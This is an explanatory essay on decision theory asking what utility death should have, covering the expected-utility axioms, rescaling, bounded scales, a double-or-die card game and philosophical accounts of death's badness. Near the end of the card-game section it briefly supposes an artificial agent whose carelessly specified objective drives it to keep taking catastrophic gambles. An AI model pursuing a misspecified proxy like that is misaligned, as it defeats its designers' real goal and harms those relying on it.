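# The utility of death: whether an agent's survival belongs on the same scale as everything else it values

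## What it means to give death a utility

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) should choose given its beliefs and desires. In this theory, the utility of death is the number that represents the outcome in which the agent dies. Suppose a woman crosses a road and sees that she has dropped a $10 bill on the other side. If she goes back, she will almost certainly be $10 better off, but there is a very small chance that a car will kill her. Most people would go back, and in doing so they treat death as far worse than losing $10 but still on the same scale. The usual convention sets the utility of death at zero. Whether zero is the right number, and whether any number could be wrong, depends on what the scale measures.

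The standard theory holds that an agent should maximise expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, take each of its possible outcomes, multiply the utility of that outcome by its probability, and add up the results. If p is the chance that a car kills her, going back has the expected utility

p × u(death) + (1 − p) × u(life with the $10),

and she should go back if this is greater than u(life without the $10). The arithmetic is easy. It is less obvious where the three utilities come from.

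### From preferences to numbers

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They derived numerical utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles. Their derivation needs four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains well.

Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences can trade from A to B to C and back to A, paying for at least one of the swaps, and end up with what it had at the start, minus the money.

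The continuity axiom matters most for death. It requires that, for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. If death is the worst outcome, the axiom implies that a small enough chance of death is worth accepting for a modest gain. Many people recoil from this when they hear it stated, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably risk crossing the street for a dropped $10 bill. The online essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* makes the same reply, using the example of a driver who goes an extra mile to save $10. Some philosophers still reject continuity, at least where the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

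Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third outcome C to a gamble between B and C, as long as C has the same probability in both gambles. Suppose two routes up a mountain carry the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal avalanche. A climber choosing between them can ignore the avalanche, however bad she thinks death is.

Independence has the best-known counterexample of the four axioms. The economist Maurice Allais noticed that many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both preferences. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people with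 these preferences are making a mistake.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. We call this function choice utility. It describes a pattern in the agent's preferences, which can exist even if the agent never calculates anything.

### Moving the zero point

Suppose an agent prefers an excellent life to an ordinary life, and an ordinary life to death. We can assign death a utility of 0 and the excellent life 100, though the 0 is only an arbitrary starting point for the scale. The ordinary life's utility then depends on which gamble between the other two outcomes the agent considers exactly as good. If the agent is indifferent between an ordinary life for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent life and a 5% chance of death, the ordinary life gets 95,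 because 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95.

The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary. Someone else might subtract 95 from every utility, which puts the ordinary life at zero, or double every utility and add 10. Both changes are rescalings, meaning they multiply every utility by a positive number and add a constant.

| Outcome or gamble | Death at 0 | Ordinary life at 0 | Doubled, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
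| Death | 0 | −95 | 10 |
| Ordinary life | 95 | 0 | 200 |
| Excellent life | 100 | 5 | 210 |
| 97% excellent life, 3% death | 97 | 2 | 204 |
| 90% excellent life, 10% death | 90 | −5 | 190 |

The ordinary life ranks below the gamble with a 3% chance of death and above the gamble with a 10% chance on every scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares rescaling to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, which are the same temperature.

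So we can't tell how bad death is just from its utility being zero or negative. The same preferences give death a utility of −95 in the second column and +10 in the third. It also makes no sense to say that the excellent life has some number of times the utility of the ordinary one, since that number changes from column to column. Ratios of differences do stay fixed. In all three columns, the step from death to ordinary life is 19 times the step from ordinary to excellent life (95 to 5, or 190 to 10).

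Death and other goods share the same units in the sense that this ratio is an exchange rate between risk of death and everything else. Under the four axioms, the rate is always finite. This agent will risk death for an excellent life if the odds of surviving are better than 19 to 1. Suppose the woman at the roadside goes back for the $10 when the crossing carries a one-in-100-million chance of death. Then the difference in utility between living and dying is, for her, less than about 100 million times the difference that $10 makes. This doesn't imply that she would die for $1 billion, because a gamble in which death is certain has only the utility of death, which is below the utility of the life she already has.

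Rescaling is harmless only if it covers every outcome. Suppose someone adds 100 to the two living outcomes in the first column, making the ordinary life 195 and the excellent life 200, but leaves death at 0. The gamble with a 3% chance of death now has an expected utility of 194, so the agent who used to accept it turns it down. This mistake is easy to make because many models treat death separately from the other outcomes.

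The economics paper *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* starts with a chance p of survival, a utility a(c) of living with consumption c, and an arbitrary constant M for the utility of death, so that expected utility is p × a(c) + (1 − p) × M. Subtracting M from the utility of both states leaves p × [a(c) − M]. Death now has utility zero, but M remains in the bracket, which measures how much better it is to be alive with c than to be dead.

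A shared zero does not make two people's utilities comparable either. If both put death at 0 and the best life at 100, one may regard the difference between those outcomes as enormous and the other as slight, even if their preferences among gambles are identical.

### Four things called utility

So far, "utility" has meant choice utility. The word has other meanings, and arguments about death often shift from one to another. At least four different numbers could be called the utility of a complete course of events, which includes a person's life and everything that happens in the world around it.

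Experiential utility measures how pleasant or painful an agent's life is from the inside, and some writers count it in units called hedons. Self-regarding value utility measures how good the course of events is for her by her own standards, which can include things she never feels. For example, she may want her friends not to deceive her, even if she would never find out. Impartial value utility measures how good the course of events is from a moral point of view in which strangers count as well. Some writers count both kinds of value utility in utilons. Choice utility reflects what she would actually choose.

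Value and experience can differ in practice. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them even though one hurts him. People with healthy memories also make choices that don't match their experience. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and in another trial did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 69% of the 32 volunteers chose it when asked which they would repeat. The difference between value and experience is plainest at death, as when a parent buys life insurance for the sake of events she will not be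 there to experience.

Only experience has a natural zero, a state between pleasure and pain that is neither. Kahneman and colleagues use this state to fix the zero of their scale, much as "neither hot nor cold" fixes a midpoint for felt temperature. Their first axiom is that adding a neutral stretch to a series of experiences leaves its total utility unchanged. With two further axioms, they show that the total is the sum over time of the (suitably transformed) utility of each moment. Multiplying such a scale by a positive number is still allowed, but adding a constant to each moment is not, because it would make neutral moments good or bad.

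The axiom about neutral experience implies that the time after death has zero utility. By the axiom, a life that ends today has the same total utility as one that continues for ten more years in a perfectly neutral state. Death today therefore adds what ten neutral years would add, which is nothing. Forty good years already lived still count toward the total for the whole life, but every option now open to the agent includes them, so leaving them out is another harmless rescaling.

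Value utility has no obvious neutral point of this kind. The parent with life insurance cares how things go after she is dead, so by her standards value does not stop accruing when she dies. Choice utility, as the table showed, has no natural zero.

The claim that an agent who cares only about experience must put death at zero and maximise expected experience needs a further premise, that choice utility ought to be proportional to the amount of experience. Suppose an excellent life contains twice as much good experience as an ordinary one, so that the totals are 0 for death, 50 for an ordinary life and 100 for an excellent one. An agent who maximises expected experience will accept any risk of death up to 50% for the excellent life. The agent in the table accepts a risk of at most 5%, but it too might care only about experience. Both agents satisfy all four axioms. The cautious agent's choice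 utility is not proportional to the amount of experience, and showing that this is an error would require a separate argument for the premise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think choice utility corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while others think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. On the second view, once we know which risks of death an agent would accept and for what, we know everything about what death is worth to it.

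### Bounded and unbounded scales

A utility scale is bounded above if there is a finite number that no outcome's utility exceeds, and bounded below if there is one that no outcome's utility falls below. Rescaling can change the value of a bound but cannot create or remove one. Death need not be the lowest point on the scale, since someone who would rather die than spend years under torture gives that torture a lower utility than death.

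An upper bound on utility limits the risk of death that an agent will accept. If nothing could be better than the excellent life in the first column of the table, at 100, then an agent with an ordinary life, at 95, will not accept more than a 5% chance of death for any prize. Without an upper bound, there is no such limit. Even if the chance of survival is one in a million, some prize worth more than 95 million will make the gamble better than the ordinary life. For the same reason, a card game in which every winning draw doubles the player's utility can go on forever only if the scale has no upper bound.

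The game theorist Robert Aumann took this as a reason to think that utility must be bounded. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* restates his argument that if utility were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, there would be a prize large enough to make risking death preferable to a long and happy life. The paper accepts this argument against unbounded utility but not against infinite utility. On an unbounded scale, every outcome has a finite utility, but no utility is the largest. If a long and happy life had infinite utility, no prize of finite utility would be worth risking it for, so Aumann's argument would not apply.

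Some technical results also require utility to be bounded. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory that derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, and *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) notes that utility has to be bounded in his setting. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) treats a similar result as a serious problem. A natural condition for making utility a continuous function of, say, wealth also makes it bounded, which excludes the square root and the logarithm, two functions that economists often use. Both rise without limit as wealth grows, and the logarithm also falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

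### Four possible death values

Anyone who builds a model of choice under a risk of death has to settle on a death value, and there are four candidates.

The first is to give death a utility of zero. This can be just a convention, as in the economics paper that subtracts M from the utility of every state, in which case it assumes nothing about death. It can also be a substantive claim, for instance that death is worth the same as a stretch of neutral experience.

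The second option is to give death a finite utility other than zero. If all the other utilities shift by the same amount, the agent makes the same choices as it did with zero. The number matters when something else, such as a measure of pleasure or income, has already fixed the utilities of the living outcomes. Lowering death's utility by 100 then has the same effect as raising the utility of every living outcome by 100 and leaving death's unchanged, which was enough to change the agent's decision about a 3% risk.

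The third option is to give death a utility of minus infinity. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion chance of death is as bad as an even chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot produce such a value, because every utility in it is a real number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an outcome of infinite disutility violates the continuity axiom.

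The last possibility is that death can't be assigned a utility, because the agent has no settled preference between death and certain other outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this kind of doubt about completeness, asking whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

More often the modeller leaves death out, and the result depends on how. Dropping death from the sum and changing nothing else is the same as giving it a utility of zero, which is misleading unless death is already at zero on the scale. Averaging only over the cases in which the agent survives treats death as exactly as good as the average outcome among survivors. The last gamble in the table then scores 100 instead of 90 and beats the ordinary life, and it would do so even if its chance of death were 99%.

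## The card game that doubles utility or kills

A player draws from an infinite deck of cards. Half of the cards show a star, a tenth show a skull, and the rest are blank. Each time she draws a star, the dealer doubles her utility for the rest of her life. If she draws a skull, he kills her. A blank card changes nothing. She can stop whenever she likes, and she knows that the dealer is honest and can do anything he promises. How many cards should she draw?

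The game dates from 2009, when it came up as a possible problem for an argument that rational agents will sooner or later bring about their own extinction. If death has a utility of 0 and her present utility is u, then one draw has the expected utility

0.5 × 2u + 0.4 × u + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4u,

which is more than u for anyone whose life is better than death. A second version from the same year leaves out the blank cards, so that 90% of the deck doubles her utility and 10% kills her. Blank cards only slow the game down, so we will use the second version from here on. A draw is now worth

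0.9 × 2u + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8u.

A player who has just doubled her utility faces the same choice with 2u in place of u. Another draw would again multiply her expected utility by 1.8, so it seems that she should keep going. At one card a second, she has about a 0.998 chance of being dead within a minute and roughly a 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵ chance of surviving an hour.

Few people would play like this. Perhaps that means she shouldn't maximise expected utility. But it could also mean that 0 is the wrong number for death, or that nobody could double her utility sixty times.

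### No best place to stop

Suppose the player must commit to a number of draws before the first card, and she enjoys her winnings only after the last one. Her present life has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. If she plans to stop after n draws, she survives with probability 0.9ⁿ and then has a utility of 2ⁿ, so the plan's expected utility is 0.9ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.8ⁿ.

| Cards drawn | Chance of survival | Utility if alive | Expected utility |
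|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1,024 | 357 |
| 20 | 0.12 | about 1 million | about 127,000 |
| 60 | 0.0018 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| No limit | 0 | – | 0 |

Whatever number she writes down, the next number up is 1.8 times as good, so expected utility grows without limit and no finite plan is best. Writing "no limit" is the worst plan of all, because she will eventually draw a skull with probability 1. That plan has an expected utility of 0, and she could have had 1 by refusing to play.

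*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes several puzzles with this structure. In one of them, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. When the day in Hell is nearly over, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and the man accepts for the same reason. God repeats the offer every day, and the man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

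In another of their puzzles, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking the first piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more piece carries no penalty, and if she takes infinitely many, she'll be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

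Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's argument fails if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. When there are finitely many combinations, at least one is best, and any best one must include every piece that is worth taking whatever else she takes. With infinitely many combinations there may be no best one, and then it doesn't follow that she should take each piece. They conclude that no number of pieces is the right one. We can only rank the options, for example by saying that a million pieces is a better choice than a thousand.

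This explains why the card player shouldn't write "no limit", but it doesn't make the finite plans seem more sensible. Picking a larger number gets Eve more apple, whereas it brings the card player closer to certain death. The ranking puts 1,000 cards above 60, although her chance of surviving 1,000 cards is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Anyone who finds the 60-card plan absurd needs another reason to reject it.

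The problem gets worse if she decides one card at a time and the dealer offers a new card every day, even if she refused the last one. If she is going to draw finitely many of the other cards, drawing today's card multiplies her expected utility by 1.8. If she is going to draw infinitely many of them, she will die anyway, so today's card makes no difference. Eve is in the same position, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept the uncomfortable conclusion that if she is sure her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take each piece, and she loses the Garden without having made an irrational decision.

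On their view, Eve's problem is that she can't bind herself. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when she gets there she will have a good reason to take one more. The binding also has to be extremely strong. They credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve has even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. Similarly, a card player who has sworn off the game but has a tiny, constant chance of relapsing each day will eventually die of it.

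The puzzle changes if her first refusal ends the game. If she expects to stop at the next card, she should draw this one, since that is 1.8 times as good as stopping now. If she expects never to stop, she should stop now, because her present life is better than certain death. But that reason will be equally good at the next card, and if she expects to act on it then, she should draw this card after all. So no prediction about her later choices is consistent with her making the best choice at every card.

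The same kind of trouble can arise without death. The philosopher Pruss (2022) describes a gamble that someone can take every day by giving up half a unit of utility. The chance of winning halves each day, but the prize is always large enough to make the gamble favourable. With probability 1, there comes a day after which the gambler never wins again, and he keeps giving up half a unit a day for eternity. Pruss concludes that maximising expected utility in each choice is not always the best policy. So the decision to set the utility of death at zero doesn't explain the whole problem with the card game.

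The table assumes that the player enjoys nothing until she stops. If she instead draws one card a year and enjoys her winnings in between, the expected utilities of the successive years are 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, which have no finite sum. Never stopping then has an infinite expected utility rather than none, even though she can expect to live only about ten years. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can't rank this plan, because every utility in the theory is a finite number.

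### Making death worse

A natural reply is that 0 is far too generous to death. Most people care much more about staying alive than about having more pleasure, so perhaps death should get a large negative number. Let death have a utility of −D. A single draw is then worth taking if

0.9 × 2u − 0.1 × D > u,

which simplifies to u > D/8. With D = 1,000, a player whose present utility is 1 refuses, because one draw has an expected utility of −98.2. She would need a utility of more than 125 before a single card tempted her.

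So far the penalty seems to work. But suppose that she can commit herself to several cards at once. If she starts at 1, a plan of n draws has the expected utility

1.8ⁿ − D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Cards drawn | Chance of death | Expected utility with D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | −98 |
| 7 | 52% | −460 |
| 11 | 69% | −44 |
| 12 | 72% | 439 |
| 20 | 88% | about 126,600 |

Eleven draws are worse than not playing, but twelve are much better. This is because the penalty can never lower her expected utility by more than D, however many cards she draws, while 1.8ⁿ grows without limit. A larger penalty only increases the number of draws she needs to make playing worthwhile. Each thousandfold increase in D adds about twelve draws, so she needs 24 if D is a million and 36 if D is a billion.

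The middle of the table shows how a series of bad bets can add up to a good one. Each of the first seven cards lowers the expected utility of a player's plan. But if she wins all seven, her utility is 128, just above the threshold of 125, and every card after that is worth drawing on its own. A player who looks only one card ahead refuses the first card, so she stays alive because of her short planning horizon, not because of how bad death is. A player who looks twelve cards ahead accepts a 72% chance of death, and if she survives, she is back in the original game, which has no best place to stop.

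Giving death a utility of minus infinity would stop the player from drawing any cards, but it would also stop her from crossing the road, since that carries some risk of death. No finite penalty can stop her from drawing as long as the prizes can grow without limit, so we should examine the prizes instead.

### Making the prizes matter less

Suppose the dealer doubles the player's value utility, V. Her choice utility doesn't have to be proportional to V, just as it doesn't have to be proportional to experience. If she always prefers more V to less, her choice utility can be any function that rises with V. It might rise more and more slowly as V grows, in which case she is averse to risk.

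For example, let her choice utility be ln(V + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. Death has V = 0, which gives it a choice utility of 0 too, and her life starts at V = 1. She should draw another card if

0.9 × ln(2V + 1) > ln(V + 1).

At the first card, the left side is about 0.99 and the right side about 0.69, so she draws. At the ninth, V = 256 and the two sides are 5.62 and 5.55, so she draws again. At the tenth, V = 512 and the two sides are 6.239 and 6.240, so she stops. Planning further ahead wouldn't change her decision, since drawing two more cards from this point would be worth only 6.18.

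Her choice also depends on her starting point. If her life is already at V = 1,000, drawing a card is worth about 6.84 and refusing is worth about 6.91, so she never draws.

A bounded function stops her sooner. Let her choice utility be V/(V + 10), which starts at 1/11 when V = 1 and gets closer and closer to 1 as V grows but never reaches it. She should draw if

0.9 × 2V/(2V + 10) > V/(V + 10),

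which is true whenever V is below 40. Starting from 1, she draws at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which makes six cards, and stops at 64.

Each of these players has a best plan and eventually stops, but neither is cautious. The first accepts a 61% chance of death over nine cards, and the second a 47% chance over six. Both started with lives that, by their own standards, could have been much better.

The two functions also give different results when the dealer offers more. The logarithm rises slowly but has no upper bound, so the first player seems to stop at V = 512 only because doubling V is too small an offer. The dealer can instead offer to double her choice utility, which means squaring V + 1 and so raising V from 512 to 263,168. If he can deliver that, the draw is again worth 1.8 times what she has, and the original problem returns.

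The dealer can't do this to the second player for long. Once V is above 10, her choice utility is above one half, so he can't double it because it can't exceed 1. At V = 64, he could still tempt her with a prize of about 247, but not by doubling V to 128. At V = 90, her choice utility is 0.9, and no prize would persuade her to take another 10% risk of death.

Even so, an upper bound doesn't protect her from a long series of gambles. Suppose that the dealer tailors each prize so that the next draw is only just worth taking. Each draw then raises her choice utility by the same factor by which it lowers her chance of survival. If death is at 0, her chance of surviving the whole series can fall as low as

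(choice utility at the start) ÷ (upper bound).

For the second player this is 1/11, so she could accept a total risk of death of nearly 91%. The bound limits her risk, but the limit is strict only if her life is already close to the best she can conceive of.

We might say a person's utility is bounded just to stop her drawing cards, but whether there is any other reason to think so depends partly on what she cares about. It is hard to imagine being 2⁶⁰ times as happy as one is now, and the idea may be meaningless. But a dealer who can do anything could offer to save everyone else in the universe from death and unbearable suffering. Someone who gives every stranger the same weight as herself might accept a 99.9% chance of her own death for that. Someone else might care a little less about each additional person. If each one counts for 1% less than the one before, infinitely many people count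 for only 100 times as much as the first, so the dealer eventually can't double her utility by saving more people.

Arntzenius and colleagues would make a bound on utility part of rationality only as a last resort. They give the example of Methuselah, who would give up a certain dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem perfectly coherent, and only an unbounded scale can represent them. This seems right, but it shows only that a rational agent may have unbounded utility. Methuselah is still vulnerable to the card game.

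The same disagreement returned after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been willing to bet the whole world on repeated double-or-nothing coin flips. The online essay *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* makes a case for taking such a bet. A commenter doubts that the argument can rescue expected-value maximisation, and points out that philosophers have found implausible consequences of refusing such gambles as well as of accepting them.

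### What the dealer doubles

It is unclear what the dealer promises when he offers to "double" utility. When we set death at −1,000 and life at 1, we assumed he would turn the 1 into a 2. The inventor of the game objected to calculations of this kind. He argued that rescaling never changes an expected-utility maximiser's choices, so we can always set death at 0 and present life at 1. A draw is then worth 1.8, however bad anyone thinks death is.

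He was right about rescaling, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The player's choices stay the same only if the outcomes stay the same, and doubling utility gives different outcomes on different scales. To convert the scale with death at −1,000 to the scale with death at 0, we add 1,000 to every utility and divide the result by 1,001.

| Outcome or gamble | Death at −1,000 | Death at 0 |
|---|---|---|
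| Death | −1,000 | 0 |
| Present life | 1 | 1 |
| Small prize | 2 | 1.001 |
| Large prize | 1,002 | 2 |
| 90% small prize, 10% death | −98.2 | 0.901 |
| 90% large prize, 10% death | 801.8 | 1.8 |

The small prize, which doubles the player's utility on the scale in the first column, improves her life by only 1/1,001 of the distance between death and the life she has now. The large prize, which doubles her utility on the scale in the second column, improves her life by the whole of that distance. On both scales, she refuses to gamble for the small prize but accepts the gamble for the large one. So the two sides in this dispute agree about the value of each gamble but have different prizes in mind.

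Two variations on the game show this. In the first, the skull card means fifty years of torture followed by a horrible death, for the player and everyone she knows. In the second, it means listening to someone scratch a chalkboard for fifteen seconds. In both games, we can assign 0 to the skull card, 1 to her present situation and 2 to the prize, which makes a draw worth 1.8. But on this scale, the prize has to be as much better than her present situation as the skull card is worse. In the chalkboard game, the prize might be a few seconds of pleasant music. In the torture game, it has to be so good that she would give up her present situation for an even chance of the prize or the torture, and there may be no such prize.

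The online essay *Pinpointing Utility* allows us only to compare utilities and to aggregate them into the utility of a gamble. It doesn't allow doubling a utility unless someone has first chosen a zero point.

Experiential utility is an exception because it has a natural zero. But even an agent who cares only about experience can turn down a gamble that would double its experiential utility at a 10% risk of death. Whether death should be assigned a utility of zero is a separate question.

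The promise is unclear in another way. Suppose the first star takes her utility from 1 to 2. If the dealer is promising that her whole future will be worth exactly 2, whatever she does next, that figure already includes the effect of every card she will draw, and no later card can raise it to 4 without making the first promise false. We avoided this problem by reading the promise as "2 if you stop here". The dealer could also promise her *at least* 2.

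If the dealer means choice utility, with death at 0 and the player's current life at 1, then the prize is one for which she would just be willing to accept an even chance of death, because 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. She will therefore accept the game's 10% risk of death for the same prize. If she wouldn't, the prize didn't double her utility and the dealer has misdescribed it. If her preferences violate the axioms, she has no choice utility to double. So the game can't be evidence against maximising expected utility, since we had to assume that she does so in order to describe the game.

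One answer to this objection is that people don't have a finished list of preferences. They have to work out what they want, and one way is to look at what a theory recommends and ask whether they accept it. A machine that maximises expected utility, with adjustable settings for the probabilities and utilities, would accept an offer to double its utility at a 10% risk of death, whatever its settings. If a person thinks carefully about the offer and still refuses, no settings will make the machine choose as she does, and she has learned that she shouldn't let it decide for her.

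For a single card, the objection seems stronger than the answer. Someone who can't think of any life so good that she would accept an even chance of dying to get it can refuse the card without breaking any axiom. On a scale with death at 0, her present life is already more than halfway to the upper bound, so no dealer could double its utility.

For a long series of cards, though, the answer has some force. Suppose we describe sixty lives to her, each better than the last, and at every step she agrees that she would accept a 10% chance of death to move to the next life. None of these judgements assumes that she maximises anything. But if she also obeys the four axioms, she must prefer a 0.18% chance of the sixtieth life, and death otherwise, to the life she has now. She may well refuse. She would then have to take back one of her sixty judgements or give up an axiom, and it isn't obvious which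 she should do. She would also have learned something about her preferences that the definition of "double" didn't guarantee.

Another answer is that the function an agent maximises may be only a proxy for some other goal. The designer of an artificial agent may have specified the function carelessly, and evolution may have given people desires that only roughly track survival. If such an agent keeps getting risky chances to multiply the function's value, it will keep taking them and will almost certainly lose everything before long. That would be a disaster for the original goal, even though each choice was correct by the function's standards.

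The critic replied that any function whose expectation an agent maximises already determines which risks are excessive. An agent that finds the recommended risks excessive should therefore change either the function or its opinion about the risks. This is true, but a designer who wrote down the wrong function may find out only after the agent has started drawing cards.

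## The lottery winner and the prisoner: whether death has one value

In the card game, the skull card had the same utility no matter who drew it. But suppose two people might die painlessly tonight. One has just won the lottery and become the most admired person in her field. The other is the prisoner of a psychopath who will torture him for years and then kill him. Dying tonight would be a disaster for the lottery winner but a release for the prisoner, so it seems wrong to give both deaths the same utility, whether zero or any other number.

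This objection comes from the same 2009 debate as the card game. The person who raised it foresaw the obvious answer, that death is worse than what the winner can otherwise expect and better than what the prisoner can. They still doubted that the two deaths have the same value. The obvious answer is enough if utility measures experience, but if utility measures value, the doubt is justified for a different reason.

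### Zero in both cases

Suppose the lottery winner has 40 years left, each with an experiential utility of 10, and the prisoner has 5 years left, each with a utility of −20. Neither will experience anything after death.

| From tonight on | Lottery winner | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on | 400 | −100 |
| Dies tonight | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from dying | 400 | −100 |

Death has a utility of 0 for both the lottery winner and the prisoner, but the loss from dying differs. We find each person's loss by subtracting the second row from the first. The prisoner's loss is negative, so dying tonight benefits him.

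Broome (1993) argues in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* that the badness of death consists entirely in its being worse than staying alive. He thinks we can restate every claim about what is good as a claim about what is better than what. If someone asks whether it is terrible to die at 82, we can reply that it is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and Broome thinks there is almost nothing left to ask. Comparisons don't fully describe some other properties, such as width. When physicists say that an electron has zero width, they mean more than that nothing is narrower.

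We can test this by putting one person in both situations, which also avoids comparing utilities between people. A fair coin will decide whether a woman wins the lottery or falls into the hands of the psychopath. She has to choose, before the toss, which of these two futures a painless death will replace. If it replaces the lottery win, her expected utility is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50.

If it replaces the torture, her expected utility is

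0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 0 = 200.

She has a very strong preference about when to die, even though both deaths have a utility of 0, because the lives differ in utility by 250.

Giving the two deaths different values would count the same loss twice. Suppose a doctor offers the lottery winner an operation that would raise the value of her remaining years from 400 to 440 but has a 5% chance of killing her. If death is set at 0, the operation is worth 0.95 × 440 = 418, which is more than the 400 she has if she declines, so she should accept. If we set her death at −400 because she has so much to lose, the operation is worth only 398 and she should refuse. But the 400 she stands to lose was already counted as the value of declining.

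The same mistake makes the prisoner give up hope too early. Suppose he could die painlessly now or wait for a rescue that would give him a future worth 400, and that waiting without being rescued is worth −100. If death is worth 0, waiting is better when the chance of rescue is above 20%. If we value his death at +100 because it would spare him that suffering, waiting is better only when the chance is above 40%.

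### Epicurus's challenge

All this assumes that a loss can be bad for someone who never experiences it. The Greek philosopher Epicurus apparently denied this. He wrote that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad lies in sensation and the dead have none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument. Only pleasant experiences are good in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves. Being dead isn't an experience, so it isn't bad in itself. Anything else can be bad for a person only by causing her bad experiences, and being dead causes none, so it isn't bad for her. The argument doesn't apply to a painful process of dying, which can be bad.

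If the argument worked, it would also show that death does the prisoner no good. By the same reasoning, an anaesthetic wouldn't benefit a surgical patient by sparing him pain, since it causes no pleasure. The argument wrongly assumes that something can be good or bad for us only by causing pleasure or pain. It can also harm us by preventing good experiences or benefit us by preventing bad ones.

This is the basis of the deprivation account, on which death is bad because of the good things it takes away. Nagel (1970) gave the account its best-known defence in *Death*, but he also rejected the idea that only experience matters. He imagined an intelligent adult reduced by a brain injury to the mental state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but most people would consider it a terrible misfortune for him.

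Broome thinks Nagel took an unnecessary risk here, because a committed hedonist (someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter) will deny that the contented man is worse off for any reason except lost pleasure. The hedonist can already answer Epicurus. Suppose you win a lottery, but because of a computer fault you never find out or receive the prize. If the prize would have given you pleasure, the fault was bad for you, although it caused you no pain. This seems right, so an agent who cares only about experience still has a reason to avoid death.

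It is also hard to see how anyone could act on Epicurus's conclusion. If it means that the lottery winner should be indifferent between a painless death and living on, then she should be indifferent between death and a life worth 400, and also between death and a life worth 440. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between the two lives. But she prefers the life worth 440, which contains more of the only thing she cares about, so no utility function fits all of these preferences.

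Epicurus had another argument, which is harder to answer. Death hasn't harmed us while we are alive, and once we are dead, there is nobody left to harm, so there seems to be no time when the harm happens. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, answers that death does harm us, but not at any particular time. He compares it to an editor cutting the last chapter of a book. The book loses six thousand words, although the remaining pages are unchanged. We find the loss by comparing the whole book with the longer one the publisher would have printed, and we find the harm of death in the same way, by comparing whole lives.

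Nagel himself suspected that the deprivation account leaves something out. He borrowed an example from Robert Nozick in which people grow from spores that someone could have hatched thousands of years earlier. Being born late would deprive a person of thousands of years of life. She might regret this, but Nagel thought she wouldn't feel about it as many people feel about death. An agent that only adds up good years would treat the two losses alike.

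### Zero welfare or none

The philosopher Ben Bradley argues in *Well-being and death* (2009) that death is bad for someone at the times after her death when she would otherwise have been living well. To compare her welfare at those times with what it would have been, he has to give the dead a level of welfare, and he sets it at zero.

*Well-being and Death* (Luper 2009), a review of Bradley's book, discusses Bradley's main argument that people have a level of welfare while they are dead. An anvil is about to hit a man called Kris, and it will either kill him instantly or leave him in a coma for ten years before he dies. It seems reasonable for Kris not to care which. Bradley concludes that both futures have the same value for Kris, and that Kris must therefore have a level of welfare while he is dead.

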